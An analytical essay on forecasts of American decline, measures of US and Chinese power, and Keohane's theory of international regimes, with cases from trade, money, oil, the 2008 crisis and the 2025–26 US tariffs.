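In the late 1980s and early 1990s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Paul Tsongas, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1992, said that the Cold War was over and Japan had won. *The Coming War with Japan* was a 1991 bestseller.

According to *Relative Capability of Major Powers in the International System, 1950-1995*, Japan's output rose from 3.8 per cent of America's in 1950 to 12.2 per cent in 1965 and 36.7 per cent in 1977. This growth made forecasts of American decline look reasonable. If it had continued at the same rate, Japan would have drawn level in about 1989. Instead, Japan's output peaked at about 70 per cent of America's in the mid-1990s and has since fallen to about 14 per cent.

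Such an extrapolation is flawed for two reasons. First, a poor country can grow quickly by adopting methods that richer ones have already developed, but this becomes harder as it catches up. In 1988, Huntington saw signs that the Japanese model was already producing smaller gains.

Second, the figures convert yen into dollars at market exchange rates, so they also reflect currency movements. Japan's output rose from 19.8 to 32.3 per cent of America's between 1970 and 1974, but much of the rise came from a stronger yen and higher Japanese prices, not from extra production.

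### From primacy to decline and back

After the fifth wave, opinion swung to extreme confidence in the United States. In 1998 the economist Rudi Dornbusch declared that the American expansion "will run forever", but a recession began in 2001. In 2002 Kennedy himself wrote that "nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power". Friedberg dated the peak of confidence to 1 May 2003, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat operations in Iraq.

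As the occupation went badly, the same commentators revised their views. In 1990 Charles Krauthammer had announced a "unipolar moment", with the United States as the only superpower, but by 2006 he thought the country was "past the apogee". In 2004 Fareed Zakaria compared American dominance with Rome's, and four years later he published *The Post-American World*. Much of this change came before the 2008 financial crisis, which deepened the pessimism.

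Kagan objected that the foundations of American power could not have changed so much in a few years. He pointed out that the United States had also suffered deep crises in the 1890s, 1930s and 1970s, and was stronger relative to other countries a decade after each. His point about timing is convincing, but his precedents are weaker. The United States emerged so strong from the 1930s largely because a world war devastated its rivals, which makes that recovery a poor basis for expecting another.

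Forecasts about China have also depended on recent events. Goldman Sachs's 2003 study predicted that China's economy would overtake America's in about 2040, assuming that Chinese growth would slow smoothly and that American productivity would grow more slowly than in the past. After the financial crisis, the bank's economist Jim O'Neill brought the date forward to 2027. By 2022, when Chinese growth had slowed, Goldman Sachs had moved it back to about 2035.

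Such dates depend heavily on the assumed gap in growth rates. If China's output in dollars started at 65 per cent of America's and grew three percentage points a year faster, it would catch up in about 14 years. With a gap of one point, it would take about 43 years.

Another wave of decline forecasts followed Donald Trump's election in 2016, which many in Washington took as a sign that the country's economic model had failed. The wave continues today. In May 2026 the New York Times published an essay declaring the American empire "officially in decline", but it is too early to judge such claims.

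### Goldstein's projection

Goldstein made one of the most detailed forecasts to come from cycle theory. He explained it in *The Past and the Future*, a chapter of his 1988 book, and derived it in four steps:

1. He located the present in the long wave. Production growth had turned down in about 1968, war between great powers in 1975 and inflation in 1980.
2. He assumed that the downswing in production would last about 25 years, as earlier ones had, so the next upswing would begin around 1995.
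3. In his theory, war turns up some years after production, and prices turn up after war. This gave a war upswing from 2000–05 to 2025–30 and a price upswing from 2010 to 2035.
4. Great-power wars had usually peaked late in an upswing. The Second World War was an exception, but he expected the older pattern to return, which put the greatest danger in about the 2020s.

He combined this with an estimate of how far American hegemony had declined. He thought the United States in 1980 was roughly where Britain had been in 1872, so he expected the early twenty-first century to resemble the years from 1893 to 1914.

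| Projection | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Production upswing, 1995–2020 | A boom in the late 1990s and fast growth in China, but a financial crisis in 2008 and weak productivity growth in rich countries afterwards | Partly right |
| Information technology as the next leading sector | Computers and telecommunications led the boom | Right |
| War upswing, from 2000–05 to 2025–30 | Great powers fought in Afghanistan, Iraq and Ukraine, but not directly against one another | Partly right |
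| Price upswing, 2010–35 | Low inflation until 2020, then a surge in 2021–22 | Mostly wrong so far |
| Greatest danger of great-power war around the 2020s | No such war by December 2026 | Cannot be scored yet |

Goldstein's projection for the American economy was more accurate than most rival projections. In the late 1980s many people assumed that slow growth would continue, but Goldstein thought growth was cyclical and expected a recovery within about a decade. However, he also wrote that an upturn in the late 1980s was about as plausible as one in the late 1990s, which made the forecast hard to get wrong. His choice of computers as the leading sector was also an obvious one by 1988.

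The war forecast is harder to judge. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began one of the deadliest wars involving a great power since Vietnam, and relations between the United States and China are much worse than they were in 2000. But Goldstein forecast only a danger of war and gave no probability. He thought a war over leadership was conceivable by about 2010 if American hegemony declined quickly. With a moderate decline the danger would be high around 2020, and with a slow one it might not arrive until the second half of the century. His projection is therefore compatible with a decade with or without such a war.

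He was less accurate about who the rivals would be. The challenger he discussed at length was the Soviet Union, which he thought might overtake the United States in the coming decades, though he called this debatable. He quoted an economist who thought it absurd that an arms race could bankrupt the country. He also expected protectionism to grow as American hegemony weakened, but trade was becoming freer by most of the measures Webb and Krasner collected.

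Goldstein refused to call his projection a prediction. He wrote that long cycles were "particularly ill-suited to prediction" and gave three reasons, the first two of which he took from the political scientists John Freeman and Brian Job:

- There have been only a few great wars from which to project the next one.
- There is only one world system, so nobody can check a generalisation against another.
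- Each cycle lasts so long that the world may change fundamentally before the next.

These are good reasons, and they apply equally to Modelski's calendar. They also mean that Goldstein's partial successes are weak evidence for his theory, because one case is too few to either refute or confirm a projection.

### Modelski's later date

Modelski did not share the view that American leadership was nearly over in the 1980s. According to Goldstein, Modelski compared the 1980s and 1990s with the period from 1848 to 1873, when Britain was still far ahead of its rivals. On that comparison, an American decline like Britain's after 1873 would begin only around 2000.

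Modelski's timing has held up better than that of Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner, who saw American hegemony ending a generation earlier. American military dominance was overwhelming in the 1990s, and China's rise became a serious challenge only after 2000. Modelski was less accurate about the intervening years. His scheme made them a phase of delegitimization, but in the 1990s many former communist countries were trying to join the institutions that the United States had founded.

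The founders of hegemonic stability theory went wrong by extending a recent trend, while Modelski relied on a calendar in which a leader's decline takes several decades to begin. His calendar may have been right either because his theory was better or by luck, and one case is not enough to tell which.

### Whether the United States had lost its hegemony

Some scholars denied that the United States had declined much. The political scientist Bruce Russett, in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?* (1985), complained that the literature simply assumed a decline. Gilpin had written that American order was "in a state of disarray" by the 1980s, and Keohane had written that hegemony would "not be restored in our lifetime".

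Figures on resources supported both sides of the debate over American decline. By the estimates in Goldstein's chapter, the American share of output among the leading capitalist economies fell from 70 to 40 per cent between 1950 and the early 1980s. American companies ranked among the world's fifty largest manufacturers in thirteen industries in 1956 but in only seven by 1981, while Japan went from none to three. Yet Russett calculated that Soviet output had risen only from 29 per cent of the American level in 1950 to 41 per cent in 1983. He concluded that the United States was still clearly the most powerful country.

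Russett's more original argument distinguished a state's *power base*, such as its factories, money and weapons, from its *control over outcomes*, which is its ability to get the results it wants. The American power base had shrunk, but the results that mattered most to Washington had largely continued. The rich capitalist countries were prosperous and at peace with one another, and the Soviet Union remained contained. He also thought that many of these benefits went to the United States in particular and were not public goods, and that the spread of American culture helped to preserve them.

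The distinction is useful, but control is hard to measure. Western Europe and Japan wanted peace and prosperity too, and might have pursued them without American pressure. Showing that American power produced a result requires evidence that the result would have been different without it.

Judging by outcomes also makes the United States of 1950 look weaker. Kagan listed many early failures, including the communist victory in China in 1949, the Soviet atomic test that same year, and the invasion of Egypt by Britain, France and Israel against American wishes in 1956. He called the belief that the United States once got its way everywhere a "nostalgic fallacy". If American control over outcomes was always limited, part of the apparent decline comes from overestimating how much control the country used to have.

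Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, made a broader case in *The Persistent myth of lost hegemony* (1987). She distinguished relational power, the ability to make another state do something, from structural power, the ability to shape the conditions under which all states act. A blog post on her article, *Can you guess the source?* (2011), explains the four kinds of structural power:

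- *Security.* The ability to protect people from violence or threaten them with it.
- *Production.* Control over how goods and services are produced.
- *Finance.* Control over credit, which lets a country obtain purchasing power without first producing or selling anything.
- *Knowledge.* Influence over what knowledge people create and who gets it.

Strange judged that the United States was dominant in all four. Output statistics count a factory's output in the country where it stands, but an American company may own the factory, design its products and decide whether to close it. Strange pointed out in *Future of American Empire* that American companies still held the world's largest stock of direct investment abroad. Japanese companies were investing more each year, but this only narrowed the gap.

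Events in the next decade supported her argument. In the late 1990s, according to Phenomenal World, about 35 per cent of the world's high-technology production took place in the United States, compared with 21 per cent in Japan. The United States accounted for 91 per cent of software sales and 77 per cent of aerospace sales.

Strange's approach explains why falling shares of output can mislead, but it has no threshold for losing hegemony and no rule for combining the four kinds of power. Ownership also gives a government less control than it may appear to. An American company with factories in another country has to obey that country's laws, and its interests may conflict with Washington's.

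### American and Chinese power in 2026

The same dispute has returned with China. Even by gross domestic product (GDP), the most common measure, which country ranks first depends on how output is converted to a common currency. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast that in 2026 the United States would produce about 26 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates and China about 17 per cent. At purchasing-power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, China's share is about 20 per cent and the United States' is 14 to 15 per cent.

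Market exchange rates are better for measuring what a country can buy abroad, such as oil or foreign machinery, while purchasing-power figures are better for measuring what it pays for at home, such as soldiers' wages and ships from its own yards.

Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, argued in a 2018 article, *The Power of Nations*, that both versions overstate the strength of populous countries because they are *gross* measures, which count what a country produces without subtracting what it has to spend on feeding, policing and protecting its people. *Net* resources are what remains for use against rivals. Nineteenth-century China had an enormous economy but lost wars to much smaller countries because most of its output went on keeping its people alive.

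Nobody has complete data on such costs, so Beckley proposed a shortcut, multiplying GDP by GDP per head. Suppose two countries each produce 100 units, one with 10 people and the other with 50. Their GDP is equal, but the first scores 100 × 10 = 1,000 and the second 100 × 2 = 200.

The formula captures something important, but it is crude. It equals GDP squared divided by population, and there is no reason why power should follow exactly that rule. It also makes a rising country's score grow quickly. If Chinese output per head doubled while the population stayed the same, China's score would quadruple.

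Mandle (2025), in *Modelski’s Long Cycle Revisited*, compared military power as well, and set the United States and China beside Britain and Germany before the First World War. The table gives the challenger's strength as a percentage of the leader's. Its GDP rows use International Monetary Fund forecasts.

| Measure | China relative to the United States | Germany relative to Britain, 1914 |
|---|---|---|
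| GDP at market exchange rates, 2026 | 65% | – |
| GDP at purchasing-power parity, 2026 | 137% | – |
| GDP times GDP per head, market rates, 2026 | 10% | – |
| GDP times GDP per head, purchasing-power parity, 2026 | 46% | – |
| Composite index of population, industry and military resources, 2016 | 174% | 114% |
| Naval tonnage, 2020 | 23% | 43% |
| Combined land, sea, air and missile forces (China in 2022) | 39% | 63% |

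China is therefore anywhere from a tenth as strong as the United States to well ahead of it, depending on the measure. The composite index gives the highest figure because it counts population and steel, which matter less in modern war than they did in 1914. Mandle considered the combined military measure more useful because it has predicted the winners of wars better than naval tonnage has. By both military measures, China was further behind the United States than Germany was behind Britain in 1914.

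The military figures are several years old and omit recent additions to the Chinese fleet, including its third aircraft carrier. The American lead has also narrowed. The US share of world naval tonnage fell from 44.6 per cent in 2010 to 40.8 per cent in 2020, while China's rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 9.5 per cent in 2020. Mandle extended these trends to forecast shares of 36.6 per cent for the United States and 14.2 per cent for China in 2040. The same kind of extrapolation failed with Japan, and China is building ships much faster than it did at the start of the period.

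The American share is below the 50 per cent that Modelski and Thompson required of a world power, but this does not show that American leadership has ended. The count Mandle used includes many smaller warships and gives Britain only 28.5 per cent in 1865, compared with 58 per cent in Modelski and Thompson's data.

Even Britain's decline, the usual model for America's, depends on the measure used. Kagan wrote that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from over 30 per cent in 1870 to under 15 per cent in 1910, and that rivals had ended its naval dominance by 1897. But Mandle found that Britain's share of naval tonnage rose from 29.9 per cent in 1885 to 31.8 per cent in 1914.

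### What the failed forecasts count against

The failed forecasts are good evidence against the forecasters' methods. Many forecasters extended a recent trend, and others took a recession or a lost war as the start of a permanent decline. Waves of these forecasts have appeared about once a decade whether or not American power was falling, so a new wave is very weak evidence of decline.

But the failed forecasts are poor evidence that the United States will stay ahead. Friedberg, who had studied Britain's decline, warned that "past performance is no guarantee of future results". If a country eventually loses its position, every earlier forecast that it was about to do so will have been premature. A list of failed forecasts about the United States also leaves out countries where such warnings proved right. Around 1900, Britons worried about decline, and within fifty years Britain was no longer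 a leading power.

Some warnings may also have proved wrong because people acted on them. Huntington argued that declinists "play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting". After Sputnik, Congress spent more on science, education and defence, and strong growth followed in the 1960s. Friedberg thought Reagan's tax cuts and military build-up in the early 1980s also fitted Huntington's argument.

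This explanation fits only some of the waves. American fears did not cause the collapse of Japan's property and share prices, and the Soviet economy failed mainly for internal reasons. In both cases the United States kept its lead partly because its rivals' economies weakened. Huntington's argument is also hard to refute, because a supporter can credit any recovery to earlier warnings. To support it in a particular case, historians would have to show that the warning changed a policy and that the policy improved the country's position.

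The American Interest's *The Canard of Decline* (2013) described declinism as a morality tale, meant to change behaviour rather than measure anything. That description fits the missile gap well, but not Kennedy or Goldstein, who both based their arguments on data. The motive for a forecast also has no bearing on whether it is true. A politician who exaggerates a rival's strength to win votes may still be right that the rival is catching up.

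### The case that decline is now real

The strongest argument that this wave differs from earlier ones is that the challenger is larger. By Russett's figures, Soviet output was 41 per cent of America's in 1983, and Japan's peaked at about 70 per cent. China's output already exceeds America's at purchasing-power parity, and no other country had matched American output on any standard measure since the late nineteenth century.

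This also undermines an earlier reply to Kennedy. In an American Heritage interview about his book *Bound to Lead*, the political scientist Joseph Nye rejected the comparison with Britain. Britain had faced a rising Germany around 1900, he argued, whereas America's military rival, the Soviet Union, was in severe decline. He was right at the time, but today's main rival is much stronger than it was a generation ago.

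The second argument is that the United States may have lost its capacity to recover. Huntington thought renewal depended on an open political system and a competitive economy, and Phenomenal World argues that both are now in doubt. American manufacturing output more than doubled between 1975 and 2000 but fell slightly between 2000 and 2025. Boeing and Intel, which once led their industries, have struggled to make safe aircraft and advanced chips. The article also cites the repression of protest and immigration, and tariffs that both parties now defend as national security measures. If these policies weaken the economy further, alarm about decline could lead to policies that hasten it.

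The evidence of industrial decline is stronger than the evidence of political decline. The manufacturing figures cover 25 years, long enough to rule out a single recession as the cause. The political changes are recent, and the United States recovered from the serious unrest of the late 1960s. Weak manufacturing also does not prove that the country is declining overall, because American companies lead in software and services, and artificial intelligence could become another source of renewal.

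China's output at market exchange rates fell from about three quarters of the American level in 2021 to about two thirds in 2026. A weaker currency and falling prices explain part of this, just as a stronger yen exaggerated Japan's rise in the 1970s, but China's growth has also slowed. Even Phenomenal World argues that the United States could remain the strongest of several powers, and that China cannot become a hegemon without an ideology that appeals to other countries.

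On present evidence, the United States has declined substantially relative to China since 2000, but its share of world output has hardly fallen since the early 1970s. The difference matters because the theories depend on different measures. Power transition theory concerns the gap between two states, so on its terms the danger of war has grown, and China has already overtaken the United States in GDP at purchasing power parity. Theories that link an open world economy to the size of the leading economy have less change to explain, since the United States still produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, as it did when Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner wrote.

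## Cooperation after American dominance weakened

By the early 1980s the United States' share of rich countries' output was nearly a third smaller than in the early 1950s, yet most of the institutions it had sponsored were still working. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) still lent to countries that ran short of foreign currency. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), had just agreed on another round of tariff cuts. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) explained how such institutions could outlast the dominance of the state that founded them.

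### Keohane's argument

Keohane accepted his opponents' premises. He assumed that governments are rational, care only about their own interests and have no authority above them to enforce their agreements. Many scholars concluded from this that states would cooperate little unless a hegemon organised them. He thought this did not follow, and argued in five steps:

1. *States share interests.* In a closely connected world economy, governments can often gain by adjusting their policies to suit one another.
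2. *Agreements fail anyway.* Negotiating is expensive, and each government fears that the others will cheat.
3. *Regimes lower these costs.* They supply information, a place to negotiate and a standard for judging conduct.
4. *Regimes are easier to keep than to create.* Once a regime is running, its members have the information and contacts that its founders lacked.
5. *A hegemon may therefore help to found a regime without being needed to maintain it.*

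He defined cooperation as mutual adjustment, not friendliness. If every government's policies already suited the others, nobody would need to cooperate, but even friendly countries need to cooperate on trade. They all gain from trade overall, but each government is tempted to protect industries that imports hurt, which shifts the harm to workers abroad.

Keohane began his explanation of why agreements fail with an example from the economist Ronald Coase in which one succeeds. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, or the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the factory has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, which leaves both $5,000 better off without a government having to step in.

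Coase's result depends on clear legal rights, full information and costless bargaining, all of which world politics lacks. Keohane therefore inverted the argument, reasoning that if private bargains succeed under those conditions, states that want bargains have a reason to build institutions that bring world politics closer to them.

Keohane considered information the most important of them and compared governments to people buying used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offers a low price for either, so owners of good cars refuse to sell, and sales that would have suited both sides never happen. Governments discount one another's promises in the same way. He concluded that a government that leaks secrets has an advantage in negotiations, because its partners can see how committed it is.

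GATT shows how a regime can help governments cooperate. Its rules defined what counted as cheating. It covered many products at once, so a government could give way on one and gain on another. A new trade barrier became a violation of GATT rather than an isolated quarrel, so the victims had a right to retaliate and the offender's reputation suffered in later talks.

The argument against hegemonic stability theory depends mostly on the claim that international cooperation is easier to maintain than to establish. Keohane supported this claim with a model of firms that collude over prices, in which a group can settle at either a high or a low level of cooperation. Moving the group from the low level to the high one takes much better conditions than keeping it at the high one. If states behave similarly, GATT could survive a hegemon's decline even if conditions became too poor to create it again.

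He did not claim that only hegemons can found regimes. Oil-importing countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 under pressure from the Arab embargo. He also did not claim that regimes always do good. Cartels are regimes too, and in the 1940s the United States deliberately limited Britain's financial reserves, which left Britain little choice but to join American plans for trade and money.

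Keohane acknowledged a weakness in the argument, since showing that an institution is useful does not show that states created it, or keep it, for that reason.

### What monitoring buys

Lake's two "opportunists" kept each other's tariffs down because each could punish the other later. Simple algebra shows when such a threat is enough. In every round, two governments each decide whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets a reward of R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both cheat. A government that cheats while the other cooperates gets T = 5.

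A government's discount factor, δ, is the value it places on a gain in the next round as a fraction of the value of the same gain now. It is close to 1 for a patient government and close to 0 for one that expects to lose office next month.

Suppose a government that catches its partner cheating never cooperates with it again. Steady cooperation is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 – δ). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 – δ). Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if

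δ ≥ (T – R)/(T – P) = (5 – 3)/(5 – 1) = 0.5.

Keohane illustrated the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2 in place of 5, 3 and 1, and these give the same threshold.

This assumes that the victim notices after one round. If it takes three, the cheater collects T three times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ has to be at least 0.79. For a government with a discount factor of 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5. Cheating is worth 6.5 if its partner notices after one round, but 10.3 if its partner needs three. The government therefore cooperates when detection is quick and cheats when it is slow, although its interests are the same in both cases. A regime that speeds up detection can therefore replace part of what a hegemon does.

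Monitoring alone cannot sustain cooperation, because the victim of cheating must also be willing to retaliate, which usually hurts it as well. Keohane remarked that against a saint or a patsy "it may pay to be a bully". Few governments would refuse to cooperate for ever after one offence, and a milder punishment deters less. If the victim gets 0 while its partner cheats, and resumes cooperation as soon as its partner does, the discount factor needed for cooperation rises to two thirds. Cooperation is also only one possible outcome, because two governments that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are.

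### Money, trade and oil

Keohane examined three areas in which the United States had dominated the post-war arrangements, with mixed results.

The central rule of the international monetary system collapsed. Under Bretton Woods, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange dollars for gold. For some years the United States kept to rules that limited its own freedom, but on 15 August 1971 it broke them without consulting other governments. By 1973 the major currencies were floating. The IMF survived and kept lending to countries in difficulty.

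The old rules had not always brought stability. In *Theories of International Regimes*, Haggard and Simmons (1987) pointed out that the commitment to fixed exchange rates had itself caused chaos in the currency markets of the late 1960s.

Trade did better, even though American and European governments gave more protection to textiles, steel and other threatened industries in the 1970s. The volume of rich countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and otherwise grew faster than their output. Much of the new protection consisted of "voluntary" export restraints, in which the exporting country agreed to sell less. An import quota would have been simpler and more profitable for the importing country, but it would have openly broken GATT's rules. Keohane took the use of export restraints instead as a sign that governments still cared about the rules.

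The inference is fair, but it shows only that GATT affected the form of protection, not that it reduced the amount. Haggard and Simmons added that a regime can weaken and expand at the same time. Compliance with GATT declined in the 1970s, while the Tokyo Round codes extended it to new subjects.

Oil is the hardest case for the theory. *Oil and Order* (2021) treats the 1970s as a partial decline of American hegemony, and the change was clearest in oil. Members of the new IEA promised to share supplies in an emergency. They faced their first serious test in 1979, when the Iranian revolution removed the world's second-largest exporter from the market.

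According to *Political Economy of World Energy*, supplies were adequate overall, but frightened European and Japanese buyers bid against one another and drove up the price. The IEA did not activate its sharing programme. Alm (1981) put the increase at 120 per cent in one year. He doubted that sharing would work in the next emergency either, because so many governments had since made private deals with producers. The Cato Institute (1981) also concluded that the importing countries had never formed a credible common policy.

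Each country was safer with more oil in its tanks, but the rush to fill them made all importers poorer. A regime should prevent this kind of failure. The importers did have a sense of common interest. In *Role of the IEA in World Energy Supplies*, Scott told an audience in 1980 that no country or region could solve the problem alone.

The agency did better later that year, when war between Iraq and Iran cut supplies again. Its members agreed to draw on their stocks and discourage panic buying, and prices rose much less than in 1979. But the Cato Institute noted that the market had already begun to weaken in 1980, so falling demand may have done as much as the agency to limit the rise.

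Gottlieb, in *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation*, used oil to argue against Keohane. In his account, a Western oil regime arose under American hegemony and collapsed when the United States lost power over oil, and later attempts to rebuild one against the exporters' cartel, OPEC, failed. This shows that a regime can collapse when its sponsor loses power, but one failure does not refute Keohane, who claimed only that cooperation is possible. Keohane later placed more emphasis on disruption. Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf (2012) drew on punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of stability alternate with bursts of change, to explain energy institutions.

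### Whether regimes did the work

Susan Strange attacked the study of regimes in a 1982 essay, *Cave! hic dragones*. She called it a passing fashion and said the word "regime" was too vague. She also thought the approach was biased in favour of order, gave a static picture of a changing world, and concentrated on governments while overlooking markets and companies.

Haggard and Simmons illustrated this vagueness with Keohane's account of an oil regime in the decades after 1945, which states had never formally set up. They replied that a handful of large oil companies, the producing countries' national laws and occasional American intervention were all that existed. In the Suez crisis of 1956 the United States used oil to put pressure on Britain and France, so the three governments hardly shared a set of expectations. American interests and power were enough to explain the outcome.

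If any regular pattern of behaviour counts as a regime, regimes are easy to find after hegemony, and finding them proves little. The same difficulty arose with trade. Strange thought that special protection for troubled industries had undermined the basis of the trade regime. John Ruggie, another political scientist, thought such exceptions were part of the original bargain, which balanced open markets against social stability at home. If Ruggie is right, it is hard to imagine what would count as a breakdown of the regime.

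Defining a regime more strictly, as an explicit agreement among several states to regulate what they do, solves part of the problem. The IMF, GATT and the IEA then qualify, but the earlier oil arrangements do not. Haggard and Simmons also observed that few scholars had tested whether regimes changed what governments did. An organisation's survival is not enough to show this, since members may keep paying for one they ignore.

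Joseph Grieco made a different objection in 1988. He argued that governments care about how much they gain relative to others, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. In his formula a government values an outcome at

U = V – k(W – V),

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds falling behind. Suppose an agreement would bring one country 2 and its rival 4. If k is 0.5, the first country values the agreement at 1 and accepts. If k is greater than 1, it refuses, although the agreement would make it richer.

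Relative gains matter even when an agreement divides the benefits equally, because a cheater gains more than its victim. In the repeated game above, if the victim gets 0, a k of 0.2 raises the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.6, and a k of 1 raises it to 0.78. Better information does not remove this obstacle and could make it worse by showing who is gaining more.

Keohane had briefly conceded that governments may resist an agreement that helps others more. Nobody can directly measure k, Grieco's term for a state's sensitivity to such gaps in gains, but it was surely higher between Washington and Moscow than between Washington and Ottawa. Grieco's objection therefore mainly limits Keohane's theory to countries that do not expect to fight one another.

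That limit suggests another explanation for what Keohane observed. The members of his regimes were mostly American allies, and Webb and Krasner complained that his book ignored the security version of hegemonic stability theory. Perhaps the Soviet threat, which they thought had helped keep trade open among allies, also held the regimes together, and information mattered much less. Keohane himself listed the need for military protection among Europe's reasons for deferring to Washington.

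However, the regimes, like open trade, outlasted the Soviet Union. In 1995 GATT's members replaced it with the WTO, where a losing country could no longer veto a ruling. China joined in 2001 and Russia in 2012. The regimes' survival counts against the alliance explanation, but not against the claim that cooperation needs a hegemon, since American dominance had also revived.

The timing of American decline creates a similar problem for Keohane's original cases. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, recalled that when American scholars took up these questions in the 1970s, it seemed natural to them that "Gulliver was shrinking". Russett and Strange later denied that the United States had lost its hegemony. If they were right, GATT and the IMF survived under a hegemon, so their survival did not test whether cooperation can outlast hegemony. Keohane would then lose most of his evidence,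 though the objection does not challenge his logic.

In his essay for E-International Relations, Modelski called regime theory and his long-cycle theory mutually supportive, and argued that regimes had come to depend less on their sponsors over time. Portugal and Spain had to enforce their 1494 division of the oceans themselves. It lasted about a century, until the Dutch and English broke it, decades after Portugal had lost its naval majority. The Universal Postal Union, by contrast, has a permanent staff and had 192 members by 2012. It began with a proposal by the American postmaster general in the 1860s, when Britain was the leading power, so even its founding did not depend on the leader.

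These examples fit Keohane's argument, but postal cooperation is an easy case because every country wants its letters delivered and none gains much by cheating. Since Modelski still thought leaders were necessary in crises, his position is compatible both with regimes surviving in calm times and with regimes failing under stress.

### The crisis of 2008

Kindleberger had thought a single stabiliser essential in a crisis like the financial crisis of 2008. The volume of world trade in goods fell by about 12 per cent in 2009. Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, argued in *The System Worked* (2014) that international institutions nevertheless prevented a second Great Depression. Leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, promised not to raise trade barriers. In April 2009 they agreed to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. No tariff war followed,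 and trade had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2010.

The contrast with the 1930s does not isolate the effect of institutions, because governments in 2008 also knew far more about fighting a slump and spent much more on welfare. Above all, the United States acted as the world's lender of last resort. The Federal Reserve, its central bank, supplied dollars to 14 foreign central banks, which lent them to their own commercial banks. This was very close to the role Kindleberger had set out for a stabiliser, and Drezner gave American leadership part of the credit. The crisis is good evidence that existing institutions help a leading state to respond, but it cannot show that they would have coped without one.

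Keohane looked back on his theory in a short rejoinder, *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016). He recalled claiming that the United States had lost the ability to make and enforce the rules, and that its "egoism" would make it less willing to invest in leadership. The claim about willingness has held up better. In December 2016, after Donald Trump's first election victory, he asked in *International Institutions In an Era of Populism, Nationalism, and Diffusion of Power* (2016) whether the American Century would continue.

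### When the United States turned on the rules

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from countries around the world. Krugman (2026), in *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*, called this a break with 90 years of American policy. The estimates in the table come from the Budget Lab at Yale University, as reported by Jeong (2026) in the Korean article *Trump's New Tariffs Expected to Recover 80% of Lost US Revenue*.

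| Date | Average American tariff |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.5% |
| April 2025, after the announcement | Nearly 23% |
| February 2026, before a Supreme Court ruling | 13.8% |
| November 2026 | 11.2% |
| With the tariffs announced on 25 November 2026 | 13.9% |

The recent figures are averages of the rates set by law, according to CFi.CN's Chinese report *Trump's New Tariffs Push the Overall Rate Back to 13.9%* (2026). Krugman estimated that importers actually paid only about 7 per cent, because many had found workarounds and the government had exempted favoured industries. That is still nearly three times the rate in January 2025.

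American judges did more to restrain the tariffs than any international body. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that rested on emergency powers (McClelland and Wong, *TPC Tariff Tracker*, 2026). The administration then rebuilt much of the tariff system under other laws. In September it banned some Canadian imports in disputes over cars, dairy products and alcohol.

The United States also withdrew from regimes outside trade. The Stimson Center's *American Supremacy Is Over, and Something New Is Coming* lists the country's departures from the World Health Organization, UNESCO and the Paris climate agreement, along with the dismantling of its foreign aid programme and the deep cuts it forced on the United Nations.

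World trade still kept growing. In October 2026 the WTO predicted that trade in goods would grow by 3.9 per cent that year, more than double its previous forecast, according to the Associated Press' *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026). CNA's *WTO hikes 2026 trade growth forecast on AI boom* (2026) explained that the main reasons were investment in artificial intelligence and companies' success in rearranging their supply chains.

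Trade has so far not collapsed as it did in the 1930s. But its volume is a poor measure of respect for the rules, because some of the goods behind the boom, such as Asian-made chips for AI companies, were exempt from the American tariffs. A better measure is the share of world goods trade on the WTO's standard terms, under which a country charges all members the same tariff. The WTO estimated that this share was still about 72 per cent in August 2025, down from about 80 per cent a few months earlier.

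The WTO's system for settling disputes had broken down earlier. Its appeal court needs three judges to hear a case. The United States began blocking every new appointment in 2017, under Trump, and by December 2019 too few judges remained. Joe Biden's administration continued to block appointments. A government that loses a case can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the court cannot hear the appeal. WTO members filed about 40 new disputes in 2018 but only five in 2020.

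In 2020 the European Union, China and other governments responded by creating a substitute appeal procedure. When Britain joined in 2025, the procedure covered more than fifty WTO members, counting each EU country separately. It binds only members that join, and the United States has not joined.

States have also concluded new agreements without Washington:

- *Pacific trade.* The United States abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017. The other eleven countries suspended 22 provisions, most of which Washington had wanted, and brought the rest into force in 2018. Britain joined in 2024.
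- *Asian trade.* Fifteen countries, including China and Japan, have belonged to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership since it began to take effect in 2022.
- *Bilateral trade.* Britain and India signed an agreement in July 2025, and the EU and Indonesia finished negotiating one two months later.
- *Health.* WHO members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics in May 2025, four months after the United States had announced its withdrawal. They left rules on sharing samples of dangerous microbes for later.

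These agreements are better evidence for Keohane's argument than his own cases were, because the leading state was absent from them or hostile to them. They show that other countries can maintain regimes without it and create new ones. But in most of them, members trade with one another on better terms than with outsiders, and none provides a lender of last resort.

### Weakening and defecting

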